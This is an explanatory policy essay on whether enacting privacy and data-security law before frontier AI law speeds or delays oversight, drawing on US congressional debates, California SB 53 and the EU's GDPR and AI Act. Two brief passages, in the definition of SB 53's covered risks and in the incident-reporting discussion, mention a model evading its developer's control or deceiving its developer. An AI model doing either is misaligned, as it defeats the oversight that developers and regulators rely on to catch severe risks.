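# Does passing data privacy and security law first speed or delay oversight of frontier AI?

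## What the dispute is about

Privacy law governs what organisations may do with information about people. A newer and much smaller body of law governs the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It addresses dangers such as help with making weapons, or cyberattacks that run without human direction. Many lawmakers, companies and advocates make the privacy-first claim that a government should pass general privacy and data-security law before it regulates AI. Opponents answer that waiting for a privacy statute delays oversight of models whose worst risks may have little to do with personal data. The two sides have real cases to argue over, because the European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) before its AI Act, and California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) before its frontier AI statute.

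The US Congress has passed neither kind of law, but in the first week of June 2026 it had proposals for both. On 3 June a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican privacy bill that supporters presented as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). A day later, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft AI bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte.

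Congress had little time for either privacy or AI legislation in 2026. The Iran war, government funding and the midterm elections already crowded the calendar in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). By September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, managing director of the privacy association IAPP, saw almost no chance of a privacy law that year. His reasons, quoted by Quinlan (2026) in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, were that few legislative days remained, no bipartisan privacy bill had momentum, and "catastrophic AI risk" was among the subjects competing for attention. A committee that spends its spring on privacy therefore has less time for AI, and worry about AI can also make a privacy bill a lower priority.

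### Privacy law and data-security law

A comprehensive privacy law applies to organisations in most sectors, unlike the older American statutes on single subjects such as credit reports or video rentals. Supporters of the SECURE Data Act counted 22 US states with comprehensive privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

The SECURE Data Act is fairly typical of data privacy bills. According to Mondaq's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act*, the bill would let people see, correct, delete and transfer the data a company holds on them, and refuse targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Companies would also have duties, including transparency and data minimisation.

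Data minimisation means that an organisation may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Butler (2025), in *Statement of Alan Butler*, gives the example of a map app. Someone who asks for directions expects the app to use her location to find the route, but not to pass it to other firms that add it to a profile of her. Two statutes can both promise "minimisation" and differ a great deal in force, depending on who states the purpose. A statute that ties the limit to the service she asked for stops the company from selling her movements, while one that accepts any purpose listed in the privacy policy lets the company escape most of the limit by writing a longer list. Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for the strict version, but the difference in drafting is real whichever side one takes.

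A comprehensive law also needs an enforcer and penalties. In many US states the enforcer is the attorney general. According to the American Action Forum's *Securing Comprehensive Privacy*, California has a dedicated privacy agency that has used its broad rulemaking power to extend the statute's reach.

A data-security law is narrower. It requires organisations to protect the data they hold and, often, to report breaches. If thieves steal customers' card details from a shop chain, privacy law governs whether the chain could keep those details and what it could use them for, while data-security law governs how well it had to guard them and whom it must now tell. The Congressional Research Service, the research office of Congress, defines a breach in *Data Security and Breach Notification Legislation* as the loss or theft of sensitive personal information, or unauthorised access to it. US federal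 law imposes security duties sector by sector, and the Service found no federal statute that specifically obliges internet companies outside those sectors to secure personal data.

Legislators often put data privacy and data security in one bill. *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (Fitzgerald, 2026), given at the June hearing, addressed a proposed "Federal Comprehensive Privacy and Data Security Law," for example. Here, "data law" refers to both.

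### Two kinds of AI law

"AI law" is a much looser term, and a good part of the dispute turns on which AI law a speaker has in mind.

Frontier AI oversight means binding duties on frontier AI developers that address severe risks. Legislators usually identify these developers by the computing power used to train their models, by their revenue, or by both. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It addresses harms on the scale of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, whether or not personal data is involved. The causes it covers include expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and a model's evasion of its developer's control.

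The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks for governing such models: six US state bills, part of the EU's code of practice, a set of international commitments and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four duties common to all nine:

- The developer writes a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger.
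- It publishes that document, often with parts removed.
- It assesses each model for dangerous capabilities.
- It takes measures to reduce the risks it finds.

Many of the nine also require reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Nearly all require developers to guard a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, against theft. This last duty resembles data security, but it protects the company's model, so a statute written to protect personal information would not cover it unless the drafters added it.

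Automated-decision law covers the use of software, sometimes quite simple software, to make decisions about individuals, for instance in hiring, lending or housing. Its duties often fall on the employer or bank that uses the software, and the typical harm is an unfair refusal. A bank may have to tell an applicant that software played a part in the decision, explain the result, offer an appeal and check for discrimination. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) classes such laws as use-specific regulation, which reflects a view that the risk lies mostly in how people use a system. It classes frontier laws as technology-specific because they single out a type of system.

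State legislators also mostly keep the two separate. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) codes each private-sector bill by the systems it covers. Among the active entries in March 2026, 13 had provisions specific to frontier or other general-purpose models, 19 had provisions specific to automated decisions, and only two had both. The tracker also flags provisions that apply only to AI trained on personal data. Six active entries had that flag, and none of them were among the 13 with provisions specific to frontier or other general-purpose models.

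Privacy law is much closer to automated-decision law. A hiring tool runs on applicants' personal data, so a privacy regulator has an interest in it. Gluck and colleagues found that no US state enacted a new stand-alone statute on high-risk automated decisions in 2025. States instead imposed substantive duties by amending existing laws, several of them privacy laws, or by making rules under them. Privacy law and AI law therefore overlap, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a comprehensive privacy law may itself include AI provisions.

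People who argue that privacy law helps prepare for AI law may be right about hiring software, but that doesn't show they are right about a model that can help build a biological weapon. Critics who call privacy law irrelevant can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by considering only the weapons risk and overlooking uses such as hiring.

### Preemption and the right to sue

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, under the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, which comes from explicit wording in a federal statute or regulation, from implied preemption, which courts infer from the law's structure and purpose. Courts may infer it when federal rules fill a whole field, as with nuclear safety, or when a company cannot obey both state and federal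 rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. They can find implied preemption even where the express clause does not cover a state law, so the drafters of a privacy bill do not fully control which state laws it will displace.

A federal statute can also leave stricter state laws in force. Suppose a state bans the sale of location data and Congress then gives everyone only a right to opt out of such sales. The state ban survives if the federal law sets just a minimum level of protection, but not if it also sets a maximum. Supporters of broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, want uniform rules for national markets, written by expert federal agencies. Opponents value state experiments and regulators who answer to local voters. The dispute matters especially for frontier AI because the binding American statutes on it are state laws, and a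 broadly worded federal clause could remove oversight that already exists.

A private right of action lets individuals sue a company that breaks a statute, without waiting for a regulator. The federal Video Privacy Protection Act, for example, sets damages of $2,500. Butler thinks such suits are essential because data collection is too vast for government offices to police alone. ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) predicts many baseless claims that would discourage new products. Congress's options are also limited because federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, which broadly means a concrete injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection Law* (2019) warns that any private right must allow for this. California takes a middle position, letting consumers sue over data breaches but leaving most of its privacy statute to public enforcers.

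### Measuring speed and delay

A data law speeds frontier AI oversight if the oversight arrives earlier, or with stronger duties or better enforcement, than it otherwise would have. It delays oversight if the reverse is true. A stall is the extreme case, in which no oversight statute passes. Nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the data law, but four things about what actually happened can be checked.

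The date of enactment is the easiest to find but the most misleading when used alone, because companies need not comply until the date of application, which can be much later. Quinlan reports, for instance, that Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have enacted privacy laws that take effect in 2027, and that Vermont's takes effect in 2028.

The strength of the duties matters as much as either date. Some of the state frontier AI measures that CSIS compared require outside audits, while under others audits are optional and developers need only disclose whether they used one. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. A legislature can act sooner by accepting weaker duties, but a timeline alone would show only that it acted sooner.

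Another issue is capacity to enforce, which includes staff, money, technical knowledge and legal powers. Butler complains that there is little enforcement or compliance in states where only the attorney general can act on a privacy law. A frontier AI law would have a similar weakness if no public official could tell a sound safety framework from a poor one.

These measures can give different results. A light statute from 2025 and a strict one from 2027 cannot be ranked on a single scale, so anyone who calls one of them faster needs to say which measure they mean.

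### How a data law could help or hinder

An enabling effect is anything in an earlier data law that makes later frontier AI oversight quicker to pass or easier to enforce. Four are plausible:

- Regulators may gain legal authority that they can use on AI at once. Many state privacy laws limit profiling, which MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* describes as a "powerful hook" for attorneys general, though it is a hook for automated decisions and does not obviously reach severe risks.
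- A legislature may find itself with an existing regulator, complete with investigators and experience of writing rules, and give it AI as a further task.
- Drafters can reuse text. A duty to report a data breach to an authority by a deadline is a ready pattern for a duty to report an AI incident.
- Public trust may grow. More than 80% of Americans worry about how companies use their data, according to surveys that Butler cites, and voters who see one technology law work may support another.

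A delaying effect is anything in the pursuit or content of a data law that makes frontier AI oversight later, weaker or less likely. "Pursuit" belongs in the definition because a bill that never passes can still use up years. Again there are four candidates:

- Privacy bills take committee time, in hearings, drafting and negotiation, that the same members and staff could have spent on AI.
- Data bills and AI bills share some disputes, so a deadlock over one can hold up the other. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has a Fresh Chance to Pass a Comprehensive Data Privacy Law* traces the breakdown of an earlier privacy negotiation to preemption, private lawsuits and rules for AI itself.
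- A preemption clause in a federal data law could displace state AI laws, or discourage states from writing them.
- Irritation with data rules may turn into a reaction against regulation in general. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate," Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for the SECURE Data Act, said at the June hearing, as IANS reported.

### Four claims about order

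People who say "privacy first" can mean different things, and so can people who object. Passing data privacy and security law first might be necessary for frontier AI oversight, helpful but not necessary, irrelevant, or harmful.

Passing a data privacy and security law first could be necessary, helpful, irrelevant or harmful to the oversight of frontier AI. If it is necessary, no legislature can establish working oversight without it, and one clear exception disproves the claim. If it is only helpful, a legislature without a data law can still establish oversight, but later or less well. One exception is then weak evidence against the claim, because that legislature might have acted sooner or better if it had passed a data law first. If the order is irrelevant, neither law affects the timing or quality of the other, even where one regularly comes first. A legislature that wants to regulate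 technology companies might pass both for that reason alone. If the order is harmful, the data law, or the wait for it, makes oversight later or weaker than it would have been.

An advocate who first calls a data law "necessary" for AI oversight, then only "helpful" when shown an exception, has changed the claim and needs different evidence for the new one. The answer may also depend on what is measured, since a data law could delay an AI statute but still improve its enforcement by supplying a regulator. Someone could accept any of the four claims and still think a privacy law well worth passing for its own sake.

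## The arguments for and against passing privacy law first

In 2023 several senior members of Congress came close to saying that a privacy law had to come before any AI law. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a conference in September that protections for personal data should be "the foundation for any AI efforts". She added, "It is paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation," according to The Record's *Federal privacy legislation is the ‘foundation for any AI efforts’*.

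A week earlier, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, had invited technology executives to the first of his AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings to prepare AI legislation. According to *Data Privacy Law Seen as Needed Precursor to AI Regulation*, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's reprint of a Roll Call article, McMorris Rodgers's spokesman complained that the meeting "focused on controls, and even licensing" and neglected the personal data that companies feed into AI. Controls and licensing are much closer to frontier AI oversight than anything in a typical privacy bill, so her office was in effect asking Congress to put frontier oversight second.

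### Supporters of the order

Most supporters had in mind the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which McMorris Rodgers's committee approved in 2022 but which never reached a floor vote. At a hearing on 18 October 2023, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "the bedrock of any AI regulation must be privacy legislation", as IAPP reported. He wanted that legislation to include algorithmic accountability as well as data minimisation, so it would itself have included some regulation of AI.

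Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, put more emphasis on timing. He told the same hearing that a comprehensive AI law would eventually be necessary but could be several years away. The ADPPA had already been drafted, and Leibowitz (2023), in *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation*, urged members to pass a privacy law in that Congress. He also warned against letting states write a patchwork of AI laws without a federal privacy law in place. If Congress had acted on this warning by preempting the states, it could have prevented the state frontier statutes.

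In the Senate, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, thought that people would not trust AI until they knew who held their data, and that a privacy law would supply that trust, "perhaps not this year". At a hearing he chaired on 12 September, Republican Jerry Moran found it "a bit annoying" to be discussing AI when Congress had not settled privacy, and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn said a privacy law "should be first step" (Duball and LaCasse, *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*).

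Words like "foundation" and "first step" are vague, though. A first step can be something that must happen before the second, or just what a speaker most wants to happen soon. The two meanings can be confused, as in the case of Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. She testified to a Senate subcommittee on 13 June 2023. The next day Blackburn (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Senate that Givens wanted a privacy law "before we begin to look at guardrails for AI".

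Givens's remarks, as reporters quoted them, were milder. MeriTalk's *Senate Judiciary Panel Chair Wants Privacy Law to Mitigate AI Harms* reports that she called for "baseline rules of the road" on the collection and use of personal information. In *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, Givens (2023) suggested that Congress require developers of AI for high-risk settings to test their systems and share the analysis with an outside regulator. She added that such a law "need not foreclose" specific regulation of highly capable foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. She proposed this AI legislation when the United States had no comprehensive privacy law.

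Four months later, her organisation's *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing* (CDT, 2023) did call a comprehensive privacy law "the first step" in protecting people against AI harms. Its examples are face recognition, hiring software, predatory advertising, scam emails and foreign governments that buy Americans' data. Given the June testimony, this looks like a plea to make privacy law a priority, not a demand that AI law wait for it.

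Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, openly made the more modest claim that a privacy law would be helpful, without claiming that it is necessary. Kerry (2023), in *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, argued that the ADPPA could give Congress a baseline for AI rules because it limited the use of personal data, banned discriminatory uses and required companies to assess their algorithms. He conceded that he might seem to treat privacy law as the answer to every technology problem, but denied that it could solve all the problems of AI.

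Other think tanks were arguing about where privacy rules belong. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, called a comprehensive privacy law the "first step" at a panel in October 2023. R Street Institute's *R Street panelists say enacting a federal privacy law is key piece* reports that the panel preferred such a law to privacy provisions in AI bills. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on “Privacy and Liability”* (2023) likewise recommends a general privacy law that applies whether or not a company uses AI. Someone could agree with this and still want a frontier AI law passed immediately, since a duty to test for weapons risks is not a privacy provision.

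The clearest plan for passing the laws in sequence came in April 2025 from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre wary of broad regulation. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout (2025) advised a House working group to pass a comprehensive privacy law first and address AI and automated decisions later in separate statutes. His main concern was that a combined bill would need a definition of AI, and a broad one could cover spreadsheets and routine marketing analysis, at a cost that small firms would feel most. He preferred a technology-neutral privacy law.

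Two further parts of Stout's plan affect frontier AI more than the order in which laws pass. He wanted federal law to displace state rules on automated decisions and harmonise state AI regulation generally, so states could lose powers before Congress had replaced their laws. He also wanted later AI statutes to cover one sector at a time and address "demonstrated harms, rather than speculative risks". Legislators write frontier AI statutes to prevent mass-casualty harms that no one has yet demonstrated, so frontier AI oversight might never qualify as the second step under that test.

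### Those who would not wait

According to the R Street Institute page, Schumer said in September 2023 that a privacy law did not have to come before AI legislation, and that AI bills on various subjects would include their own privacy provisions. His published speeches are less direct. After the first forum, he said that everyone in the room agreed government had a role in regulating AI, and he spoke of guardrails against bias, job losses and "even some of the more doomsday scenarios", but he did not mention privacy (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). In November, he called AI and data "inextricably linked" and privacy safeguards critical for trust, but did not say which law should come first (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*).

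Schumer's support for a privacy law in practice is open to doubt. *Chris Lewis Statement*, written for the November forum on behalf of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, counted him among the supporters of such a law. But Just Security's *To Legislate on AI, Schumer Should Start with the Basics* notes that he had reportedly refused to bring the ADPPA to a vote, and that his AI framework did not contain the word "privacy".

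Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told Hickenlooper's subcommittee that a federal privacy law was "absolutely critical" for safeguarding training data. He said Congress had to pass both a privacy law and AI regulation, but that the privacy law "doesn't need to be done first before moving on to AI regulation."

On the same day, another Senate subcommittee discussed a plan by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, to license companies engaged in high-risk AI development, create an independent oversight body with experienced staff, and make developers liable when their products cause certain harms. None of these measures depends on a privacy law. Kerry records that Blumenthal had also called for a federal privacy law in May, so he evidently saw no conflict in pursuing both.

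### The case for using existing powers

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told the October 2023 hearing that governments already had many of the tools they needed in privacy, consumer-protection and competition law. She argued that starting again with new frameworks "serves to delay" and gives large companies more influence over the rules. According to IAPP, she thinks the ADPPA's protections and existing regulatory powers could be an adequate baseline without a stand-alone AI law, although her written testimony allows for new rules on harms that nobody had anticipated.

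Kak's best evidence came from Italy, where the privacy regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over the mass collection and storage of personal data. It lifted the ban after OpenAI agreed to more transparency and let users keep their conversations out of training. The regulator acted under existing law, about four months after ChatGPT's release. Kak also cited an Illinois law on face and fingerprint data, under which a settlement permanently barred Clearview AI from offering its face database to most private companies.

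These successes came quickly, but in both cases the company's offence was how it handled personal data. If ChatGPT had been able to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the Italian regulator would have had no stronger case under privacy law, and OpenAI could still have ended the ban with the same disclosures and opt-outs.

Kak's proposals for future law come closer to frontier AI oversight. At the hearing she said that companies should publish impact assessments of high-risk systems before release, and that developers should not set the standards alone, because they would be "grading their own homework". The same objection applies to a developer that judges its own safety tests. A data law could include such a duty if its drafters extended the assessments to severe risks, but it would then effectively be a frontier AI law.

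### Statements since 2023

Later advocates of privacy law mostly argued that it was urgent, and fewer insisted that it pass before AI law. In July 2024 Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped to take the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), a successor to the ADPPA, through committee at the same time as some AI bills she did not name, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024). A year later, the leaders of a Senate privacy subcommittee argued that AI and the growing patchwork of state laws had made a national privacy law more pressing, according to Grande's *Sens. Step Up Push For Data Privacy Law Amid AI's Rise* (2025). Their argument is a reason to pass privacy law soon, but not a reason to delay AI law.

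Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is an example of this change. In an interview for *Top lawmaker on AI working group* (Shaw, 2024), he named privacy as a short-term priority, preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI, and dismissed the idea of "an army of evil robots". By June 2026 he had co-written a draft AI bill, though Congress had still not passed a privacy law. Stout's proposal is the main exception among these later statements because it still puts privacy law first and explains why.

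### Four premises

Together, the statements in favour of privacy first rest on four premises:

1. AI harms flow from the collection and use of personal data.
2. AI law needs rules and a regulator that privacy law supplies.
3. A legislature can pass a privacy law sooner than an AI law.
4. Passing the privacy law leaves enough time and political will for the AI law.

Few supporters stated all four premises, and a weaker claim needs fewer. Kerry's argument requires only that the harms overlap somewhat and that a bill is ready to pass. But anyone who wants frontier AI oversight to wait for a privacy law needs the fourth premise, because without it the oversight may never come.

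The premise about harm is true of much AI. In its letter, CDT gives the example of Xerox, which found that workers with long commutes were more likely to quit. The company had to avoid screening applicants by commuting time, because those workers tended to come from lower-income neighbourhoods. An address, which is personal data, would have been enough to produce unfair treatment. At the June 2023 hearing, Jennifer DeStefano described a caller who used a clone of her daughter's voice to demand a ransom. A privacy law is unlikely to deter such a caller, but it might make recordings of the girl's voice harder to obtain.

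The premise is largely false for the severe risks that frontier AI statutes address, because those harms mostly don't depend on personal data. Someone who asks a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen gives it no personal data, and the useful part of the answer is biology. A model can evade its developer's control without knowing anything about a private individual. Cyberattacks are a mixed case, because personal details help an attacker write a convincing email but are much less useful to a model looking for a flaw in a power company's software.

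### Frontier duties and their nearest relatives in data law

Even if the harms differ, AI law might still need the duties and powers that privacy law creates. The table pairs each of seven elements of frontier AI oversight with the closest duty or power in data law.

| Frontier duty or power | Nearest duty or power in data law | Does the frontier duty or power depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published privacy policy | No. A developer can set out its tests for weapons risks without any rule on personal data. |
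| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Algorithmic impact assessment, as in the ADPPA | No. Some methods carry over, but the usual subject is decisions about individuals. |
| Outside audit | Filing of assessments with a regulator | No. An audit needs qualified auditors and an agreed standard. |
| Incident report | Notice of a data breach | No. Drafters can copy the deadline and the procedure, but need a new trigger. |
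| Protection of model weights | Duty to secure personal data | Not in law. In practice many of the same staff and controls can protect both. |
| Whistleblower protection | A person's right to complain or sue over her own data | No. The whistleblower reports on an employer, and employment law is a closer model. |
| Power to stop a release | Order to stop unlawful use of data, as in Italy | No. The data power can stand in for it only where the developer has broken a data rule. |

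On paper, the closest match is between evaluations and impact assessments. The ADPPA would have required a company with at least $250 million in revenue and data on five million people or devices to assess certain algorithms within two years of enactment and every year after that. Kerry explains that the company would have described an algorithm's design, uses, training data, outputs and risks, and filed the result with the FTC. If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2022, the first assessments would have been due by the end of 2024, the year before California passed its frontier AI statute. That would have helped frontier AI oversight at least by giving companies practice in writing such documents and officials practice in reading them.

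The content of the ADPPA's rules seems less suited to overseeing frontier AI. The bill defined a covered algorithm as one that makes decisions, or helps people make them, "with respect to" personal information, a definition Kerry himself thought too broad. The risks it listed included harm to people's access to housing, employment and health care. It is hard to see how the FTC could have used these provisions to require a test of whether a chatbot can help design a virus, even if it argued that the chatbot was covered because it processes its users' messages. The bill's threshold might also have missed a new laboratory with a very powerful model and few customers, while a supermarket chain with a large loyalty scheme could have met it.

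Legislators face the same dispute over audits whether they concern a hiring tool or a frontier model. At the October 2023 hearing, Victoria Espinel, who heads the software trade group BSA, supported mandatory impact assessments but opposed requiring third parties to carry them out. She said there was no accredited body to do this and no agreed standard. Kak feared that industry would capture the standards. Settling the dispute in a privacy law would save some work later, but failing to do so could delay both laws.

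Drafters of AI incident-reporting duties can copy from existing data breach laws. ITIF notes that all 50 states have one, each with its own rules on how quickly a company must report and to whom. The drafters do need to change what triggers a report, since a model can deceive its developer or assist an attack without exposing any customer records. The security half of data law should be considered separately from the privacy half here, because it may help but was in place nationwide long before Congress took up the ADPPA.

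Leibowitz thought a privacy law might give the FTC firmer legal ground to act against some defective AI, and a larger agency with more engineers would also be useful for overseeing frontier AI. But the Just Security article argued that the FTC already had authority over many AI harms and mainly lacked money and technical staff. Congress can provide both in a budget without passing a privacy law, and it can also create a new body, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. Although Leibowitz wanted privacy law passed first, he said that existing laws and authorities were "not an adequate match for the problems created by misuse of AI".

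AI bills can also include their own data rules, much as Schumer reportedly intended. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* describes a Senate bill on chatbots for minors that combines design requirements with a ban on targeted advertising. Chatbots for minors are far from weapons risks, but a frontier bill that needed a rule on personal data could include one in the same way. Legislators therefore don't need to pass privacy law before regulating frontier AI, although it is one source of useful rules and staff.

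### Where personal data and frontier AI do meet

The strongest counterargument is that frontier models are made from data, some of it personal, a connection that a table of legal duties doesn't show. Developers train the models on huge collections of text, images and recordings, including material that ordinary users posted. IAPP's *What does AI need?* presents a data privacy and security law as one of the best ways to reduce privacy risks before companies collect data and train on it. Kerry observed in 2023 that data-protection authorities in Europe and California had already stepped in to examine where foundation models got their personal data.

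A strict law could affect how capable the models become. Techdirt's *The American Privacy Rights Act's Hidden AI Ban* warns that APRA would have confined companies to the uses of data listed in the bill, while the GDPR lets them reuse data for training if people consent. A developer with less text to train on might produce a weaker model, or produce it later. For someone worried about severe risks, that could be a benefit, though a haphazard one. The law would remove family photographs and private messages from the training data but leave scientific papers and public code, which probably matter more to a model's skill with pathogens or cyberattacks. It would also apply equally to harmless and dangerous models.

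Memorisation is a second link between the two fields. A language model can repeat passages from its training data, and Kak cites research in which computer scientists extracted such passages. She adds that certain systems can produce sensitive personal information despite safeguards and attempts to anonymise the data. If a model's weights contain recoverable personal details, a thief who copies the weights has arguably stolen personal data, and a data-security law might oblige the company to guard them after all. This would be the strongest legal link, but it is uncertain because it depends on whether regulators and courts accept that weights hold personal data. A developer that removed the memorised details would also escape the duty, even though its model would be just as dangerous if stolen.

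Security practice is the most convincing link, because it does not depend on a legal theory. Large stores of personal data attract hackers, and both CDT and Kak call them "honey pots". Data minimisation makes these stores smaller, and Kak points out that nobody can steal data a company never collected. R Street Institute's *The U.S. Senate Takes a Swing at Data Privacy and AI* also treats minimisation as a way to support security. A company that has learned to restrict access to customer records, log who copies them and detect intruders can use the same habits to protect model weights.

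Data minimisation doesn't carry over to model weights, because a developer needs to keep its weights. Frontier developers also have a strong commercial reason to protect them even without a statute. On balance, a good data-security law would make a duty to protect weights cheaper to meet and compliance easier to inspect, but it would do little for safety frameworks, capability tests or the power to stop a release.

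### The premises about time

Much of the case for passing privacy law first now depends on the legislative calendar. If privacy law can pass quickly and AI law cannot, privacy law is worth passing first even if it contributes only modestly to AI oversight. That was a reasonable bet in 2023, when a committee had already approved the ADPPA by a large bipartisan majority and no AI statute was close to passage. But there were also signs that privacy law might stall. Schumer said that everyone on the privacy panel at his November forum wanted national rules, but the panellists could not name a bill that would provide them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy*. When his group later published a roadmap for AI policy that called for a federal privacy standard, Steptoe's *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil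 AI Roadmap* described that part as "fraught with legislative hurdles".

Whether passing a privacy law leaves legislators with the time and will to pass an AI law is harder to judge from speeches. Success might give them a working coalition and confidence that they can regulate technology, or it might equally leave them tired of the subject or convinced that they have already dealt with AI. Moran's complaint in 2023 that "one issue piles up after another" suggests how the backlog looks to legislators. The European Union and California passed both kinds of law, privacy first, so their records can show how long the second law took and how much of it came from the first.

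## The European Union: from the GDPR to the AI Act

The European Union is the usual example of a jurisdiction that passed privacy law first. It had a data protection law for almost 29 years before it adopted the AI Act, its general statute on artificial intelligence. It is less clear how much the earlier law helped with the later one, especially with the AI Act's rules on frontier models, which were not in the original bill.

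### From the 1995 directive to the AI Act

In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amend and adopt it. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), the Commission feared by 1990 that differences between national privacy laws would hinder trade within the bloc. It proposed a Data Protection Directive that year, and negotiations lasted five years.

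The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive. Hoofnagle and colleagues regard it as a refinement of that law, because many of its requirements already existed. Few companies had complied with them because the fines were so small. As late as 2017, the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could impose, for tracking people for advertising. The GDPR raised penalties to a level that a large company would notice.

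| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Commission proposes the Data Protection Directive |
| October 1995 | Parliament and Council adopt the directive |
| January 2012 | Commission proposes the GDPR |
| April 2016 | Parliament and Council adopt the GDPR |
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR begins to apply |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2024 | AI Act becomes law, and enters into force on 1 August |
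| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes changes to both laws, the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | Changes to the AI Act enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | New dates for most duties on high-risk systems |

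The GDPR already applied when the Commission proposed an AI law, so the EU never had to decide which to take up first. The EU case is therefore evidence about what an existing data law contributes, but not about what happens when a legislature delays AI law until it has passed a data law.

### What the AI Act took from the GDPR

The GDPR did influence the politics of the AI Act. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become Commission president, and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, called for a "GDPR for AI" (Siegmann and Anderljung, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). By then the GDPR had changed business practice well outside Europe and other countries had copied parts of it, which made it an attractive model. The AI Act resembles the GDPR in four ways.

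One is territorial reach. The GDPR binds a company with no European office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The AI Act binds anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The two laws have much the same effect on a laboratory in San Francisco. But "placing on the market" is a term from product law, which has long required toys made in China to meet European safety rules before a shop in Lyon can sell them. The AI Act would probably have had this reach without the GDPR.

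The AI Act also sets its maximum fines the way the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act raises the ceiling to €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and sets it at €15 million or 3% for breaches by providers of general-purpose models. EU competition law already allowed fines of up to 10% of turnover before the GDPR, and Hoofnagle and colleagues describe the GDPR as an attempt to make companies take privacy as seriously as antitrust. But the GDPR showed that legislators could use such fines to regulate technology, and the drafters of the AI Act had that example to draw on.

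The AI Act borrows most clearly from the GDPR in requiring impact assessments. The GDPR requires a company to carry one out before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The AI Act requires public bodies, and some private users such as banks that score borrowers, to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights, and lets them build on the GDPR assessment if they have one. The AI Act's requirement applies to organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, not to the developers of frontier models.

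The fourth is part of the legal basis. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The GDPR rests on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns personal data. The AI Act cites both Article 16 and Article 114, which concerns the internal market, but its preamble confines Article 16 to a few police uses of AI, such as identifying people by their faces in public places. The rest of the Act, including all its rules on general-purpose models, rests on Article 114. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and gave the EU's central AI regulator more power, names only Article 114 as its legal basis.

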